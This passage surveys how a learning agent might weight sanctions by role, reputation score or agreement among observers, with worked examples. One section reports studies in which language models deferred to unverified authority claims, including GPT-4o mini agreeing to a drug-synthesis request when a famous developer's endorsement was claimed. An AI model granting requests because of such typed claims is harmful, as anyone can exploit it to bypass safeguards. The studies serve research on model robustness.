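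Cecconi and colleagues tested a simplified EMIL-A in a grid world where agents colour the cells red, black or grey, and some agents tell others which colour they must use. On average over thirty runs per condition, worlds without norm-recognising agents ended up in a single colour, while worlds with them kept two or three. None of the agents held an office, so the experiment could not test whether attention to authority would have helped.

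### Different weights for punishments and for sanctions that invoke a norm

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, extended the architecture so that an agent can come to follow a norm without calculating the costs each time. The new version, EMIL-I-A, keeps a running measure of each norm's salience and updates it from several cues, each with a fixed weight:

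| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself cooperates / defects | +0.99 / −0.99 |
| A neighbour cooperates | +0.33 |
| A neighbour defects and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
| A strategic punishment, seen or received | +0.33 |
| A normative punishment, seen or received | +0.99 |
| A message stating the norm, seen or received | +0.99 |

Both kinds of punishment penalize the target equally, but only the normative kind also signals that a norm exists. Andrighetto and colleagues adapted the values from earlier psychological research, and they justify the gap by arguing that cues with a normative motive should count for more than cues with a selfish one. A later version of the architecture keeps 0.33 for a bare punishment and 0.99 for a sanction that invokes the norm. Its designers mention the credibility and legitimacy of a norm's source among the signs people use to judge the norm's importance,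 but their six-cue formula includes neither.

These weights depend on what the punisher communicates, regardless of who the punisher is. Anyone, including a person with a grudge, can triple the weight of a punishment by adding that the act is not allowed. A message without a penalty already gets the full weight of 0.99.

EMIL-I-A does include one check on the sanctioner, based on conduct rather than institutional role. An agent counts other agents' punishments and messages only if they come from a "consistent" agent, which for punishments means one that cooperated in the same round. In the park, a warden's scolding for littering would not count if the warden had just dropped litter, while any tidy visitor's scolding would count in full. The check would exclude some hypocrites, but not a well-behaved person pursuing a private quarrel.

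That person had little opportunity in the simulation. Its 100 agents met in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Afterwards an agent could give up one unit to take four from its partner, but only if the partner had defected, so the learners never encountered punishment of an agent that had done nothing wrong. When Andrighetto and colleagues made all punishment impossible after step 600, cooperation lasted longer in populations with more agents able to internalise the norm. They did not compare different weights, so these results give no evidence that a ratio of three to one is better than equal weights.

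### Why a community may need one classifier

The strongest argument for role weights comes from a theory about ordinary people who punish without police. In *What Is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model a seller who deals with two buyers, each with personal ideas about what counts as cheating. One buyer's boycott costs the seller too little to prevent cheating, so the threat works only if both buyers are willing to boycott. A buyer who boycotts alone gives up a useful trade without deterring the seller. Even if both are angry about the same act, neither can safely boycott without knowing how the other sees it.

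A public institution that classifies acts as wrongful or acceptable can solve this problem without enforcing anything itself. If both buyers follow its classification, each can predict when the other will boycott, and the seller can predict it too. Hadfield and Weingast argue that several features of law, including public, stable and general rules, follow from what people need in order to coordinate their punishments.

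A norm learner can use a ruling from the accepted classifier to predict how many different people will sanction in the future. A scolding from one visitor mainly predicts what that visitor will do next time. If the park council declares that music is forbidden after dark, and visitors follow the council when deciding what to punish, the declaration predicts how all of them will react. The learner should then give it a large weight even if it has never seen anyone punish a musician.

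The argument supports giving the weight to whoever classifies acts, who may not be the person who punishes them. The council writes the bylaws, while the warden only applies them and may misread them. The argument also depends on members using the classification, because a council whose rules nobody consults has an official role but does not coordinate anyone. An institution is not always necessary, since the agents in the berry game of Vinitsky and colleagues settled on a shared pattern of punishment without one.

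Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) tested a learner closer to this argument in *Normative Modules*. Their agents, built on large language models, had to learn from their peers' behaviour which of several candidate institutions the group treated as authoritative, and to disregard the others. Agents with this ability coordinated their sanctions and reached more stable cooperation than agents without it. The method avoids one weakness of a badge, because an institution gains weight only when other members follow it. However, it also lets existing authority attract more deference.

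### How people respond to an official's standing

*Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) reports an experiment on whether people respond to how an official is chosen. In the experiment, 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common fund but each player does better by keeping the money. In some groups, a single monitor, either elected by the players or chosen by lottery, could penalise players. Farmers contributed more under an elected monitor, although both kinds of monitor had the same power to sanction.

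The experiment measured contributions, not beliefs about norms. Farmers may have thought an elected monitor's penalties were fairer, or felt a duty to someone they had voted for. Only the first explanation would justify a lower false-punishment rate. The experiments of Radkani and colleagues are closer to norm learning, since participants changed their view of an act more when they thought the punishing authority was legitimate. Together, the results suggest that a learner meant to predict human reactions should record how a sanctioner came to a role as well as the role itself.

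### How language models respond to role labels

An agent built on a language model may defer to roles without any explicit weights, because its training text has many examples of people obeying officials. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six language models pairs of conflicting instructions, many of them about simple formatting. Developers write the system prompt and intend its instructions to override the user's, but the models did not reliably follow this priority. Descriptions of social standing, such as authority or expertise, influenced them more than the distinction between system and user.

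*Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, included appeals to authority that the model had no evidence for. When the user asked how to synthesise the anaesthetic lidocaine and claimed that someone ignorant about AI had said the model would help, it complied 4.7% of the time. Compliance rose to 95.2% when the user attributed the assurance to a world-famous AI developer.

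The two experiments measured whether a model obeys an instruction or grants a request. Neither involved sanctions, so they don't show whether a model infers a norm when a moderator, rather than an ordinary member, punishes someone. The work on normative modules does involve sanctions, but its agents chose between institutions and did not weigh individual sanctioners by their role. The obedience results are still a reason for caution, because a model that changes its behaviour in response to a typed claim of authority is acting as if the claim were almost certainly true.

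### Where role weights go wrong

Impersonation is the most direct way to exploit a role weight. In an online forum, anyone may be able to write "moderator" beside their name, so the learner should look for an action that only a real moderator can perform, such as locking a discussion. A sanction that has no official effect, or that a real official reverses, is a warning sign. Without such proof, the learner should keep its probability that the role is genuine well below one. The table of wardens shows how much weight even a modest doubt removes.

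A genuine official can also act beyond the role. A warden may be doing so when their complaints cite no bylaw, concern acts that other wardens ignore, or continue outside the park. The learner should then give those complaints the weight of an ordinary visitor's, while keeping the warden's usual weight for litter and damaged flower beds. With a single weight for each person, a warden's good reputation for enforcing the littering rule would also add weight to their opinions about music.

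An agent needs a different correction for officials who profit from penalties. In an experiment, Xiao (2013), *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that people who know an enforcer can gain money by punishing no longer take punishment as a signal that someone has violated a norm, and punishment then influences behaviour much less. Suppose wardens keep a share of the fines and penalise innocent steps 10% of the time instead of 1%. Each fine then multiplies the odds of a norm by about 10 instead of 98. Signs of such a motive include fines that rise towards the end of a budget period and fines imposed mainly on visitors who look able to pay.

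The interest may also come with the office, so that all the officials share it and consulting more of them does not help. The limit on how much evidence the visitor who scolds guitarists can provide then applies to all the officials together. If there is a 10% chance that all wardens fine people for picnics because the park café pays for their uniforms, their fines can raise the odds of a shared norm at most tenfold. A learner that treats each warden as a separate witness would become almost certain of the norm.

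Official rules may also differ from the norms people live by. In *Order Without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers and other residents of Shasta County, California, settled disputes about straying cattle. In some parts of the county the law made the cattle owner liable for damage, and in others it generally did not. Residents mostly ignored this difference and followed their own norm that owners are responsible for what their animals do. A newcomer who gave the most weight to a judge's ruling would have learned the law accurately but been wrong about what the neighbours expected.

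Such a gap is likely when ordinary members neither follow the official rule nor enforce it among themselves. Suppose the park's wardens fine people who let dogs off the lead, but the newcomer sees thirty dogs running free while other visitors watch and say nothing. If visitors object to one in twenty breaches of the norms they share, and decide independently whether to speak, the thirty silences multiply the odds that visitors share the rule by about 0.21. The newcomer should still rely mainly on the wardens' fines to estimate what will bring a penalty, but give them little weight when estimating what dog owners and their neighbours think is wrong.

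## Setting a weight from the sanctioner's track record

A role gives every warden the same starting weight. After a few weeks in the park, the newcomer can also tell that one warden's scoldings are nearly always justified and another's often are not. A reputation score uses such a record to estimate how often a sanctioner's sanctions respond to real violations. Researchers developed the usual scoring methods for online trade between strangers, and a norm learner has to convert a score before using it as a weight.

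### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a score for marketplaces where buyers and sellers rate one another. To apply it to sanctions, let u be the number of a sanctioner's past sanctions that a later check upheld, and o the number that it overturned. Then

score = (u + 1) / (u + o + 2).

Someone with eight sanctions upheld and two overturned gets 9/12, or 0.75. Someone with no record gets 0.5.

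The added 1 and 2 come from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of an unknown probability is. Under the formula, every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any evidence arrives. The score is the average of the distribution after the evidence is included, so a single upheld sanction gives 0.67, not 1. The counts can also be fractions. If the park office agrees that a visitor broke a rule but cancels the fine as too harsh, the learner could add half a point to each count.

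The score does not show how much evidence it rests on. A record of 80 upheld and 20 overturned scores 0.79, only slightly higher than a record of 8 and 2, although it is far more reliable. *TRAVOS*, a model of trust between software agents (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), adds a measure of confidence, the probability that the true value lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is about 58% for the shorter record and 99% for the longer one.

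A sanctioner's reliability can also change over time. To account for this, Jøsang and Ismail have the learner multiply both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. A factor of 1 keeps every past result at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. Suppose a warden has 25 sanctions upheld, then starts to receive a share of the fines, and the next five are overturned. The warden's score is still 0.81 without forgetting, but drops to 0.56 with a factor of 0.9. However, forgetting also limits how high a score can go. At 0.9, the count of upheld sanctions can never exceed 10, so even a warden who is never overturned cannot score above 0.92.

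Neither model was built for learning norms. Jøsang and Ismail illustrated theirs with calculated examples, and Teacy and colleagues focused on whether agents keep their contracts. The applications to sanctioners below are untested worked examples.

### Converting a score into a likelihood ratio

A reputation score is the estimated probability that there was a violation, given that the person sanctioned someone. The Bayesian learner needs to know how much more often the person sanctions when there is a violation than when there is none. To get from one to the other, it needs the base rate b, the share of the steps the sanctioner watches that are violations:

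likelihood ratio = [score / (1 − score)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

With a score of 0.75 and a base rate of 10%, the ratio is (0.75/0.25) / (0.1/0.9), or 27.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose a visitor watches 1,000 steps, of which 100 are violations, and scolds people 40 times, 30 of them for violations. The visitor has scolded 30% of the violations and 1.1% of the innocent steps (10 of 900). Dividing 30% by 1.1% gives 27.

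The same score can produce very different weights:

| Score | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99 | 9 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 297 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 891 | 81 | 21 | 9 |

The base rate has to describe what this sanctioner sees. If 10% of steps in the park are violations, but one warden spends all day beside a flower bed where 30% are, that warden's score of 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 7. A learner that used the park-wide rate would give the warden's sanctions a ratio nearly four times too high.

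The formula gives strangers too much weight where violations are rare. Someone with no record scores 0.5 (the top row of the table) because the formula starts by assuming that half of a stranger's sanctions are justified. At a base rate of 10%, that score becomes a ratio of 9, even though the learner knows nothing about the person. At 1%, the ratio is 99, about the same as the careful warden's in the earlier examples.

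One remedy is to start the score at the base rate by adding 2b instead of 1 to the upheld count. A stranger's ratio is then 1, so their first scolding leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged, and the record of 8 and 2 gives a ratio of about 19 instead of 27. The learner could also base the starting score on the person's role. Teacy and colleagues allow for prior information of this sort when an agent has few observations.

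A score is not enough to interpret silence. A second visitor might watch the same 1,000 steps and scold people 120 times, 90 of them with good reason. Both visitors have been right three times out of four, and both have a ratio of 27, but the second reacts to 90% of violations and the first to only 30%. If the second visitor ignores an act that would violate a candidate norm, the odds of the norm fall to about 10% of their previous value, compared with about 70% if the first visitor ignores it. To use this difference, the learner has to record when each person could have spoken and did not.

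The learning agent should also keep a sanctioner's record separately for each kind of act, just as it limits a warden's weight to the warden's jurisdiction. Teacy and colleagues treat different obligations separately because an agent may be reliable in one kind of service but not in another.

### Borrowing other agents' records

The newcomer will have seen only a few sanctions from most people, but regular visitors may have seen dozens. In TRAVOS, an agent first calculates trust from its own experience and asks others only when its confidence is below a set minimum. An agent with plenty of experience gains little from others' opinions and risks being misled by them.

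The simplest way to use the answers is to add up the counts. If the newcomer has seen one of a warden's sanctions upheld and one overturned, and a regular reports eight and two, the total is nine and three, for a score of 0.71. Teacy and colleagues point out that this is as good as having seen everything oneself only if the warden treats everyone alike, the regular reports truthfully, and the newcomer and the regular agree on what counts as a success. If the warden harasses tourists but is fair to regulars, for example, the regulars will truthfully report a good record that a tourist should not rely on.

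Jøsang and Ismail reduce the influence of a report according to the reporter's own reputation. Suppose the learner has found R of the reporter's past reports good and S of them bad. It then replaces the reported u with

2Ru / [(S + 2)(u + o + 2) + 2R]

and replaces the reported o in the same way, with o in place of u at the front. The next table applies this to a report of eight sanctions upheld and two overturned, when the learner has no experience of its own.

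| Reporter's past reports | Upheld, after discounting | Overturned, after discounting | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 good, 3 bad | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 8 good, 0 bad | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Even if a reporter has a perfect record over eight reports, the learner counts ten cases from that reporter as only four. It ignores a report from a complete stranger.

The newcomer must still decide which reporters to trust. Some methods compare the reports with one another and discount those that differ from the mainstream, on the assumption that unfair reporters are a minority. TRAVOS instead weights each source by how accurate its past opinions seem to have been. If a regular praised one warden, and the newcomer then saw most of that warden's fines overturned, the regular's praise for the next warden would count for less. With this method, the newcomer can keep trusting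 one honest reporter even when everyone else is lying. However, it requires some history with each reporter, and a newcomer has little of that when it most needs advice.

### Who decides whether a past sanction was justified

All of these formulas start from counts of upheld and overturned sanctions, so somebody has to decide which sanctions were justified. A norm learner has four possible graders, and with any of them the grading can become circular, so that the grade depends on the sanctioner it is supposed to check.

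| Grader | Main cost | When it becomes circular |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the learner already knows | Covers few acts | The learner inferred the rules from the same sanctioner |
| Later rulings, such as appeals | Slow, and covers only disputed cases | The reviewer defers to the sanctioner |
| The learner's own test of the act | Risks penalties and harm | The same sanctioner responds to the test |
| Other agents' opinions | People may lie or be mistaken | The opinions came from the sanctioner |

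Known rules are usually the best place to start. If a sign at the gate bans littering and cycling, the newcomer can check whether the people scolded for those acts had done them. It should leave all other scoldings ungraded. If it counted them as mistakes, a warden who enforced a real but unposted rule would lose reputation, and the newcomer would have trouble learning that rule.

Rulings can cover unfamiliar acts, but they are a biased sample. Suppose a warden issues 100 fines, of which 90 are justified. All ten people who were wrongly fined appeal and win, while ten of the others appeal and lose. Based on the appeals alone, the warden scores 0.5 despite being right 90% of the time. At a base rate of 10%, the warden's ratio would be 9 when it should be 81. Counting every undisputed fine as justified corrects the score in this example, but it makes the score too high when wrongly fined people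 don't have time to appeal.

The learner can also do the act itself and see whether anyone sanctions it. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests this as a future alternative to asking others whether a candidate norm is real, since a neighbour might lie, but Savarimuthu and colleagues did not build it. A newcomer could use the same test to judge how reliable the irritable visitor who scolds guitarists is, by playing a guitar when that visitor is away but others are nearby.

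One afternoon without objections would be weak evidence that no norm exists. If careful visitors object to one violation in four, each silence multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 0.75, so the newcomer would have to play on eleven occasions to lower those odds twentyfold. It might annoy many people or incur a penalty. For a serious act, such as lighting a fire, the test would be irresponsible. The test also measures only whether people enforce a norm, because they may keep quiet about an act they think is wrong.

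Asking others takes much less time. Savarimuthu and colleagues compared two ways of asking in their simulated park, where four of the 100 agents punished littering. When agents could confirm a candidate norm only with a punisher, everyone had identified the norm by iteration 91 of a sample run. When they could ask any agent that already held the norm, everyone had identified it by iteration 7. But at the start only the punishers could confirm the norm, and the other agents learned it from them and passed it on. If an agent had asked twenty neighbours whether the punishers were right, all twenty answers would have traced back to the same four punishers.

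### Judging sanctioners by whom they punish

Cranefield and colleagues proposed a way to weight sanctioners without checking each of their sanctions. The learner would take trust scores for all agents from a separate trust model and expect trusted agents to comply with norms. It would give less weight to a sanctioner who often signals that trustworthy agents are breaking norms, and more to one who signals against untrustworthy agents. They expected this to improve their Bayesian learner and thought it would be fairly easy to add, because many trust models are also Bayesian, but they left testing it to future work. A brief web search found no later implementation, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

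The proposal is reasonable because a target's reputation affects how likely a sanction is to be justified. When a sanctioner has a likelihood ratio of 27, its sanction has about a 36% chance of being justified against a trusted visitor who breaks rules on 2% of steps, and about a 95% chance against an untrusted one who breaks them on 40%. If a sanctioner nearly always picks trusted targets, many of those sanctions are probably mistakes or the result of a grudge.

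The learner should not count a target's good reputation twice. In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, an act by someone who usually complies is already evidence that the act is allowed. If the target complies 98% of the time, the act multiplies the odds of a norm against it by 0.02, and the sanction then multiplies them by 27, leaving them at about half their earlier value. For a target who complies 60% of the time, the same steps raise the odds almost elevenfold. If the learner also reduced the sanctioner's ratio of 27 because the target was trustworthy, it would count that reputation twice. It could, however, use the incident to adjust the weight of that sanctioner's later sanctions. Another objection is that the proposal protects trusted agents who break norms, since anyone who sanctions them loses weight.

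Sanctioners may also use the target's reputation to decide how hard to punish. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues built agents that do this. When a partner fails to provide a service it owes, the agent checks its memory of past interactions, which was limited to 20 in the experiments. It multiplies the number of times the partner defected by the share of interactions in which the partner defected, and scales the punishment to the result. In a second version, the agents on the network path between the punisher and the partner also report the same figure from their own memories. The punisher averages their figures, then scales the punishment to the midpoint between that average and its own figure.

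Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times with 1,000 agents. When agents relied only on their own memory, every run ended with frequent defection. They had met most partners too rarely to build a record, so their punishments were smaller than the gain from defecting. When they also used other agents' reports, defection fell considerably. The simulations assumed that all reports were truthful.

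Such punishment may help compliance, but it distorts the evidence an onlooker sees. Under the first version's formula, a partner with one defection in 20 interactions receives 0.05 units of punishment, while a partner with ten receives 5 units, a hundred times as much, for the same act. An onlooker who used severity to judge how seriously the community regards the act would get very different answers depending on who had been caught. It might also miss the lighter punishment and record the act as unpunished. The onlooker should count whether a punishment occurred, and use its severity only after adjusting for the target's record.

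In these simulations, agents punished only real defections. People who expect the worst of a known offender may also scold that person by mistake, in which case the false-punishment rate depends on the target as well as the sanctioner. The base rate of violations also depends on whom the sanctioner watches. If a warden follows known offenders who break rules on half their steps, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of only 3.

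### How people can manipulate a reputation score

People have a reason to manipulate a score that gives them influence. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of the men had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales.

Two park visitors could collude in the same way by confirming each other's scoldings. Suppose one of them has had two scoldings upheld and eight overturned. At a base rate of 10%, the original formula gives that visitor a ratio of 3. Twenty false confirmations from the partner raise it to 23. Discounting the partner's reports doesn't help if the visitor has been vouching for the partner as well. Letting each grader add at most one point to anyone's record protects better, and would hold the ratio at 4. The signs of collusion are that people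 nearly always uphold each other's sanctions, and that someone's grades from a small circle differ greatly from their grades from everyone else.

Raters can also lie without colluding. Teacy and colleagues note that a reporter may exaggerate the reliability of an agent it cooperates with and understate that of a competitor. A learner should therefore be wary when a sanctioner's worst grades all come from people the sanctioner has recently punished.

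A person with a bad record can start again under a new name. Under the original formula, doing so would raise the visitor's ratio from 3 to 9. If the learner treated accounts as separate people, someone who condemned the same act from five new accounts could multiply the odds of a norm by about 59,000. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some authentication system prevents changes of identity, so they do not solve this problem. Starting strangers at the base rate would help, because each new account would then have a ratio of 1, but the first sanctions of honest newcomers would also count for nothing. The warning signs are new accounts that appear soon after an old one has lost its reputation, or several that pursue the same target.

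The painting fraud also shows how someone can earn a reputation on small matters and exploit it in a large one. A visitor might correctly scold twenty people for dropping sweet wrappers, then accuse a rival food seller of breaking a rule that does not exist. Twenty upheld sanctions give a ratio of 189 at a base rate of 10%. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If each wrapper counted as a tenth of a case, the visitor's ratio would be only 27. Forgetting old results cannot prevent this attack, because it lowers the score only after the false accusation is discovered. The learner should look for a sanction that differs from the rest of the person's record, especially if the stakes are much higher or the sanctioner stands to gain.

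## Setting a weight from agreement with independent observers

Sometimes no rule, appeal or test can show whether a sanctioner's past sanctions were justified, so the learner cannot calculate a reputation score. It can still compare the sanctioner's reactions with other people's judgements. If a visitor who scolds a cyclist is enforcing a shared norm, other visitors should also think the cyclist did wrong, including those who never heard the scolding, but there is no reason to expect the others to agree if the visitor just dislikes bicycles.

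People seem to reason in a similar way. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* proposes that people treat a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in a setting and a desire as belonging to one person, so observations of several people can all be evidence for the same norm. In one scenario, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker may ask for it to be returned. Participants' estimates of what the diner and the onlooker wanted depended on whether a norm existed. This gives the learner a reason not to dismiss observers just because they personally dislike an act, since the norm may have shaped that dislike.

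However, agreement is good evidence only if the observers are independent, meaning they did not copy their judgements from the sanctioner or from one another.

### Asking a neighbour whether a norm holds

The simulated park in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* includes a simple form of this check. An agent with a list of candidate norms picks one and asks a nearby agent whether that norm holds. A single yes is enough for the agent to adopt the norm. The agent tries the next candidate after a no, and also after a yes, because several norms may hold at once.

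In the test by Savarimuthu and colleagues, agents reached consensus much sooner when they could ask anyone than when they could ask only the four punishers, because a randomly chosen neighbour was a punisher only 4% of the time. But the faster consensus added no independent evidence, since the other 96 agents were repeating the four punishers' view.

The neighbours' answers did help identify which act was being punished. If everyone who littered had also eaten, an agent that only counts acts cannot tell which of the two provoked the punishers, but a neighbour who has learned the answer can tell it. The neighbour's answer doesn't show whether anyone besides the punishers objects to littering. A neighbour who learned the rule from a punisher will confirm it whether it is a shared norm or the punisher's private preference. Each such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even fifty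 of them leave the odds of a shared norm unchanged.

### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

When observers judge independently, their pattern of agreement shows how accurate each of them is, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating this accuracy, developed while studying errors in patient records, where the true response may be unavailable.

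The software documentation of Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes the method as alternating between two steps. The E-step uses the observers' estimated error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each item. The M-step uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again. The learner repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For norms, the learner estimates how often each observer condemns wrong acts and how often they condemn acceptable ones.

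Suppose a gardener, a jogger and a cyclist separately judge the same 100 acts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half the acts are wrong and that each observer is as likely to misjudge a wrong act as an acceptable one. A single accuracy figure then describes each observer.

| Who agrees | Acts | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final round |
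|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| Jogger and cyclist, against the gardener | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| Gardener and cyclist, against the jogger | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| Gardener and jogger, against the cyclist | 21 | 87% | 90% |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority view as correct. The gardener shares it on 87 acts and the other two on 79 each, so their starting accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
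2. Use these accuracies to judge each disagreement. When the gardener stands alone, the odds in favour of the other two are (0.79/0.21)² ÷ (0.87/0.13), or about 2.1, which is a 68% chance that they are right.
3. Count how many correct judgements each person would have, given these chances. The gardener's total is 45 × 0.99 + 13 × 0.32 + 42 × 0.87, or about 85. The jogger and the cyclist have about 74 each.
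4. Go back to step 2 with the new accuracies.

In the seventh round, the gardener alone becomes more likely to be right than the other two together. The accuracies settle at 90% for the gardener and 70% for the others. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as slow but sure, which fits this example.

The gardener gets the highest accuracy estimate because the jogger and the cyclist each agree with the gardener on 66 acts but with each other on only 58. If all three were equally accurate, every pair would agree about equally often. With the final figures, the gardener's opinion that an act is wrong multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 9, and the jogger's multiplies them by 2.3.

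To weight a sanctioner, the learner could add that person as a fourth observer. A scolding would count as "wrong", and a silence would count as "acceptable" if the sanctioner had a chance to speak. If the sanctioner turned out to scold people for 60% of wrong acts and 5% of acceptable ones, each scolding would multiply the odds that an act was wrong by 12. These rates already account for silences, so the learner would not need a separate base rate to convert them, as it would with a reputation score. Dawid and Skene did not apply their method to norms, and this extension is untested.

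The method assumes that once the true status of an act is fixed, one observer's mistakes do not make another's more likely. If they do, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose the cyclist always repeats the jogger's opinion, while the gardener is still right 90% of the time and the jogger 70%. All three agree on 66 acts, and the gardener disagrees with the other two on 34. Since the jogger and the cyclist are always in the majority, the first round gives them both an accuracy of 100% and the gardener 66%. Further rounds change nothing, so the most accurate observer ends up with the lowest score.

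The method also cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. The original 100 judgements would fit equally well if the gardener were right 10% of the time, the others 30%, and the algorithm reversed every answer. So the learner has to assume that most observers are right more often than wrong.

### Discounting observers who make the same mistakes

Observers often influence one another without copying outright. A standard correction from statistics estimates how many independent observers a group of n is worth:

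effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between any two observers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The average of many correlated judgements is therefore no more precise than the average of a few independent ones. Ten observers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent observers.

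| Observers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of ρ between its members, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent observers. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is two, so the learner gains more from adding one independent observer than from adding ninety more members of the group.

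The learner has to measure the correlation between the observers' errors rather than their answers, because two excellent observers will agree on nearly everything without influencing each other. It can estimate this correlation from acts covered by rules it already knows. Suppose two observers each misjudge 20% of those acts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the acts. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80), or 0.5.

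Applying the correction to likelihood ratios gives only a rough answer. Suppose ten observers are each right 75% of the time, so that one condemnation triples the odds that an act is wrong. If all ten condemn it independently, the odds rise about 59,000-fold. With a correlation of 0.5, the correction reduces this factor to 3 to the power of 1.8, or about 7. But if the correlation arises because everyone is equally likely to have copied one person or to have judged alone, an exact calculation gives a factor of only 3.2, barely more than the 3 from one observer. If the learner knows how people came to share an opinion, it should model that process directly.

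### Agreement without a norm, and norms without wide agreement

People can also come to agree because each of them is looking for a rule. *Why are there descriptive norms?* (Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann, 2014) models the formation of descriptive norms, which are patterns in what people usually do. Each simulated agent starts with some belief that a behaviour is regular, then revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing what others do, taking their reliability into account. Muldoon and colleagues argue that this search for regularities produces them.

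In the park, a few people might happen to walk around the lawn, and others might follow them because they think there is a rule. If the newcomer then asked ten visitors, all ten might say that people keep off the grass. Giving more weight to reliable visitors would not solve this problem, because the simulated agents already take reliability into account.

Consensus can also hide a norm that only a small community shares. Suppose that 20 of the park's 100 regulars meet by the pond on Sundays and expect silence there. If the learner asks ten regulars at random, on average only two will say that talking by the pond is wrong, and the learner will probably reject the norm. The learner may also give the Sunday group less weight. If the group's norms differ from everyone else's on 30 of 100 acts, a method that assumes a single right answer will estimate the group members' accuracy at roughly 70%,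 even if they apply their own norms perfectly.

The learner should check whether the observers who disagree with the majority agree with one another. Careless observers tend to dissent about different acts, while members of a community tend to dissent about the same ones. If the dissenters agree, the learner can keep a separate estimate for that group and place. Their agreement does not prove that they share a norm, though, because they may have copied one another or have a common interest.

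### Norms that people enforce but privately reject

Even a nearly unanimous population can mislead the learner about what its members endorse. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) models how people might come to enforce a norm that nearly all of them oppose. The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each usually with eight neighbours. Fewer than 1% are true believers, who always follow the norm and put pressure on their neighbours if too many of them break it. The rest are disbelievers, who privately oppose the norm and whose strength of conviction, S, is between 0 and 0.38.

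The model calculates the pressure on a disbeliever by subtracting the number of neighbours enforcing deviance from the number enforcing the norm, then dividing by the total number of neighbours. The disbeliever complies if the pressure is greater than S, and also starts enforcing the norm if it is greater than S + 0.125, where 0.125 represents the burden of enforcing. Centola and colleagues reason that people who comply only under pressure worry about seeming insincere, and scold others to prove that they mean it.

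At the start, all agents acted on their private beliefs and nobody enforced anything. The few true believers had almost no effect when every agent could see the whole population, or when agents could see only their neighbours and five believers were scattered at random among 995 disbelievers. But when the believers were clustered, nearly everyone ended up complying. Three adjacent believers put a pressure of 3/8 on a shared neighbour, which is enough to make about two-thirds of disbelievers enforce the norm too. Those new enforcers then put pressure on their own neighbours.

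In one run, every agent except the true believers was enforcing the norm by step 80. The believers had stopped enforcing it because nobody around them was breaking it. A newcomer at that point would see almost complete agreement and could correctly conclude that people enforce the norm. But it would be wrong to conclude that they endorse it, and no weighting of the sanctioners could correct that mistake, because every sanctioner would secretly oppose the norm and its only sincere supporters would be silent.

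In another experiment, Centola and colleagues replaced some local connections with random ones across the grid. Earlier research had found that random connections help behaviour spread, but here they hindered it. Replacing up to about 1% made little difference, but above 10% the norm no longer spread. Centola and colleagues explain that agents who see only a few neighbours can misjudge what the population thinks, and random connections give them a more representative sample. This is a good reason to consult observers from different parts of a community. It may not help once the norm has spread everywhere, because distant observers will then report the same public behaviour.

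Private answers are more useful at that stage. Centola and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group judgement they knew was false but stopped when promised anonymity. They also cite Prentice and Miller, who found that college students were less comfortable with drinking than they believed their fellow students to be. Both findings suggest that public and private views do differ, but the simulation shows only how such a norm could arise, not how common it is. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that field researchers may be unable to tell sincere supporters from people who are pretending.

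### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method for cases where a minority knows something the majority does not. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that receives more votes than respondents predicted on average.

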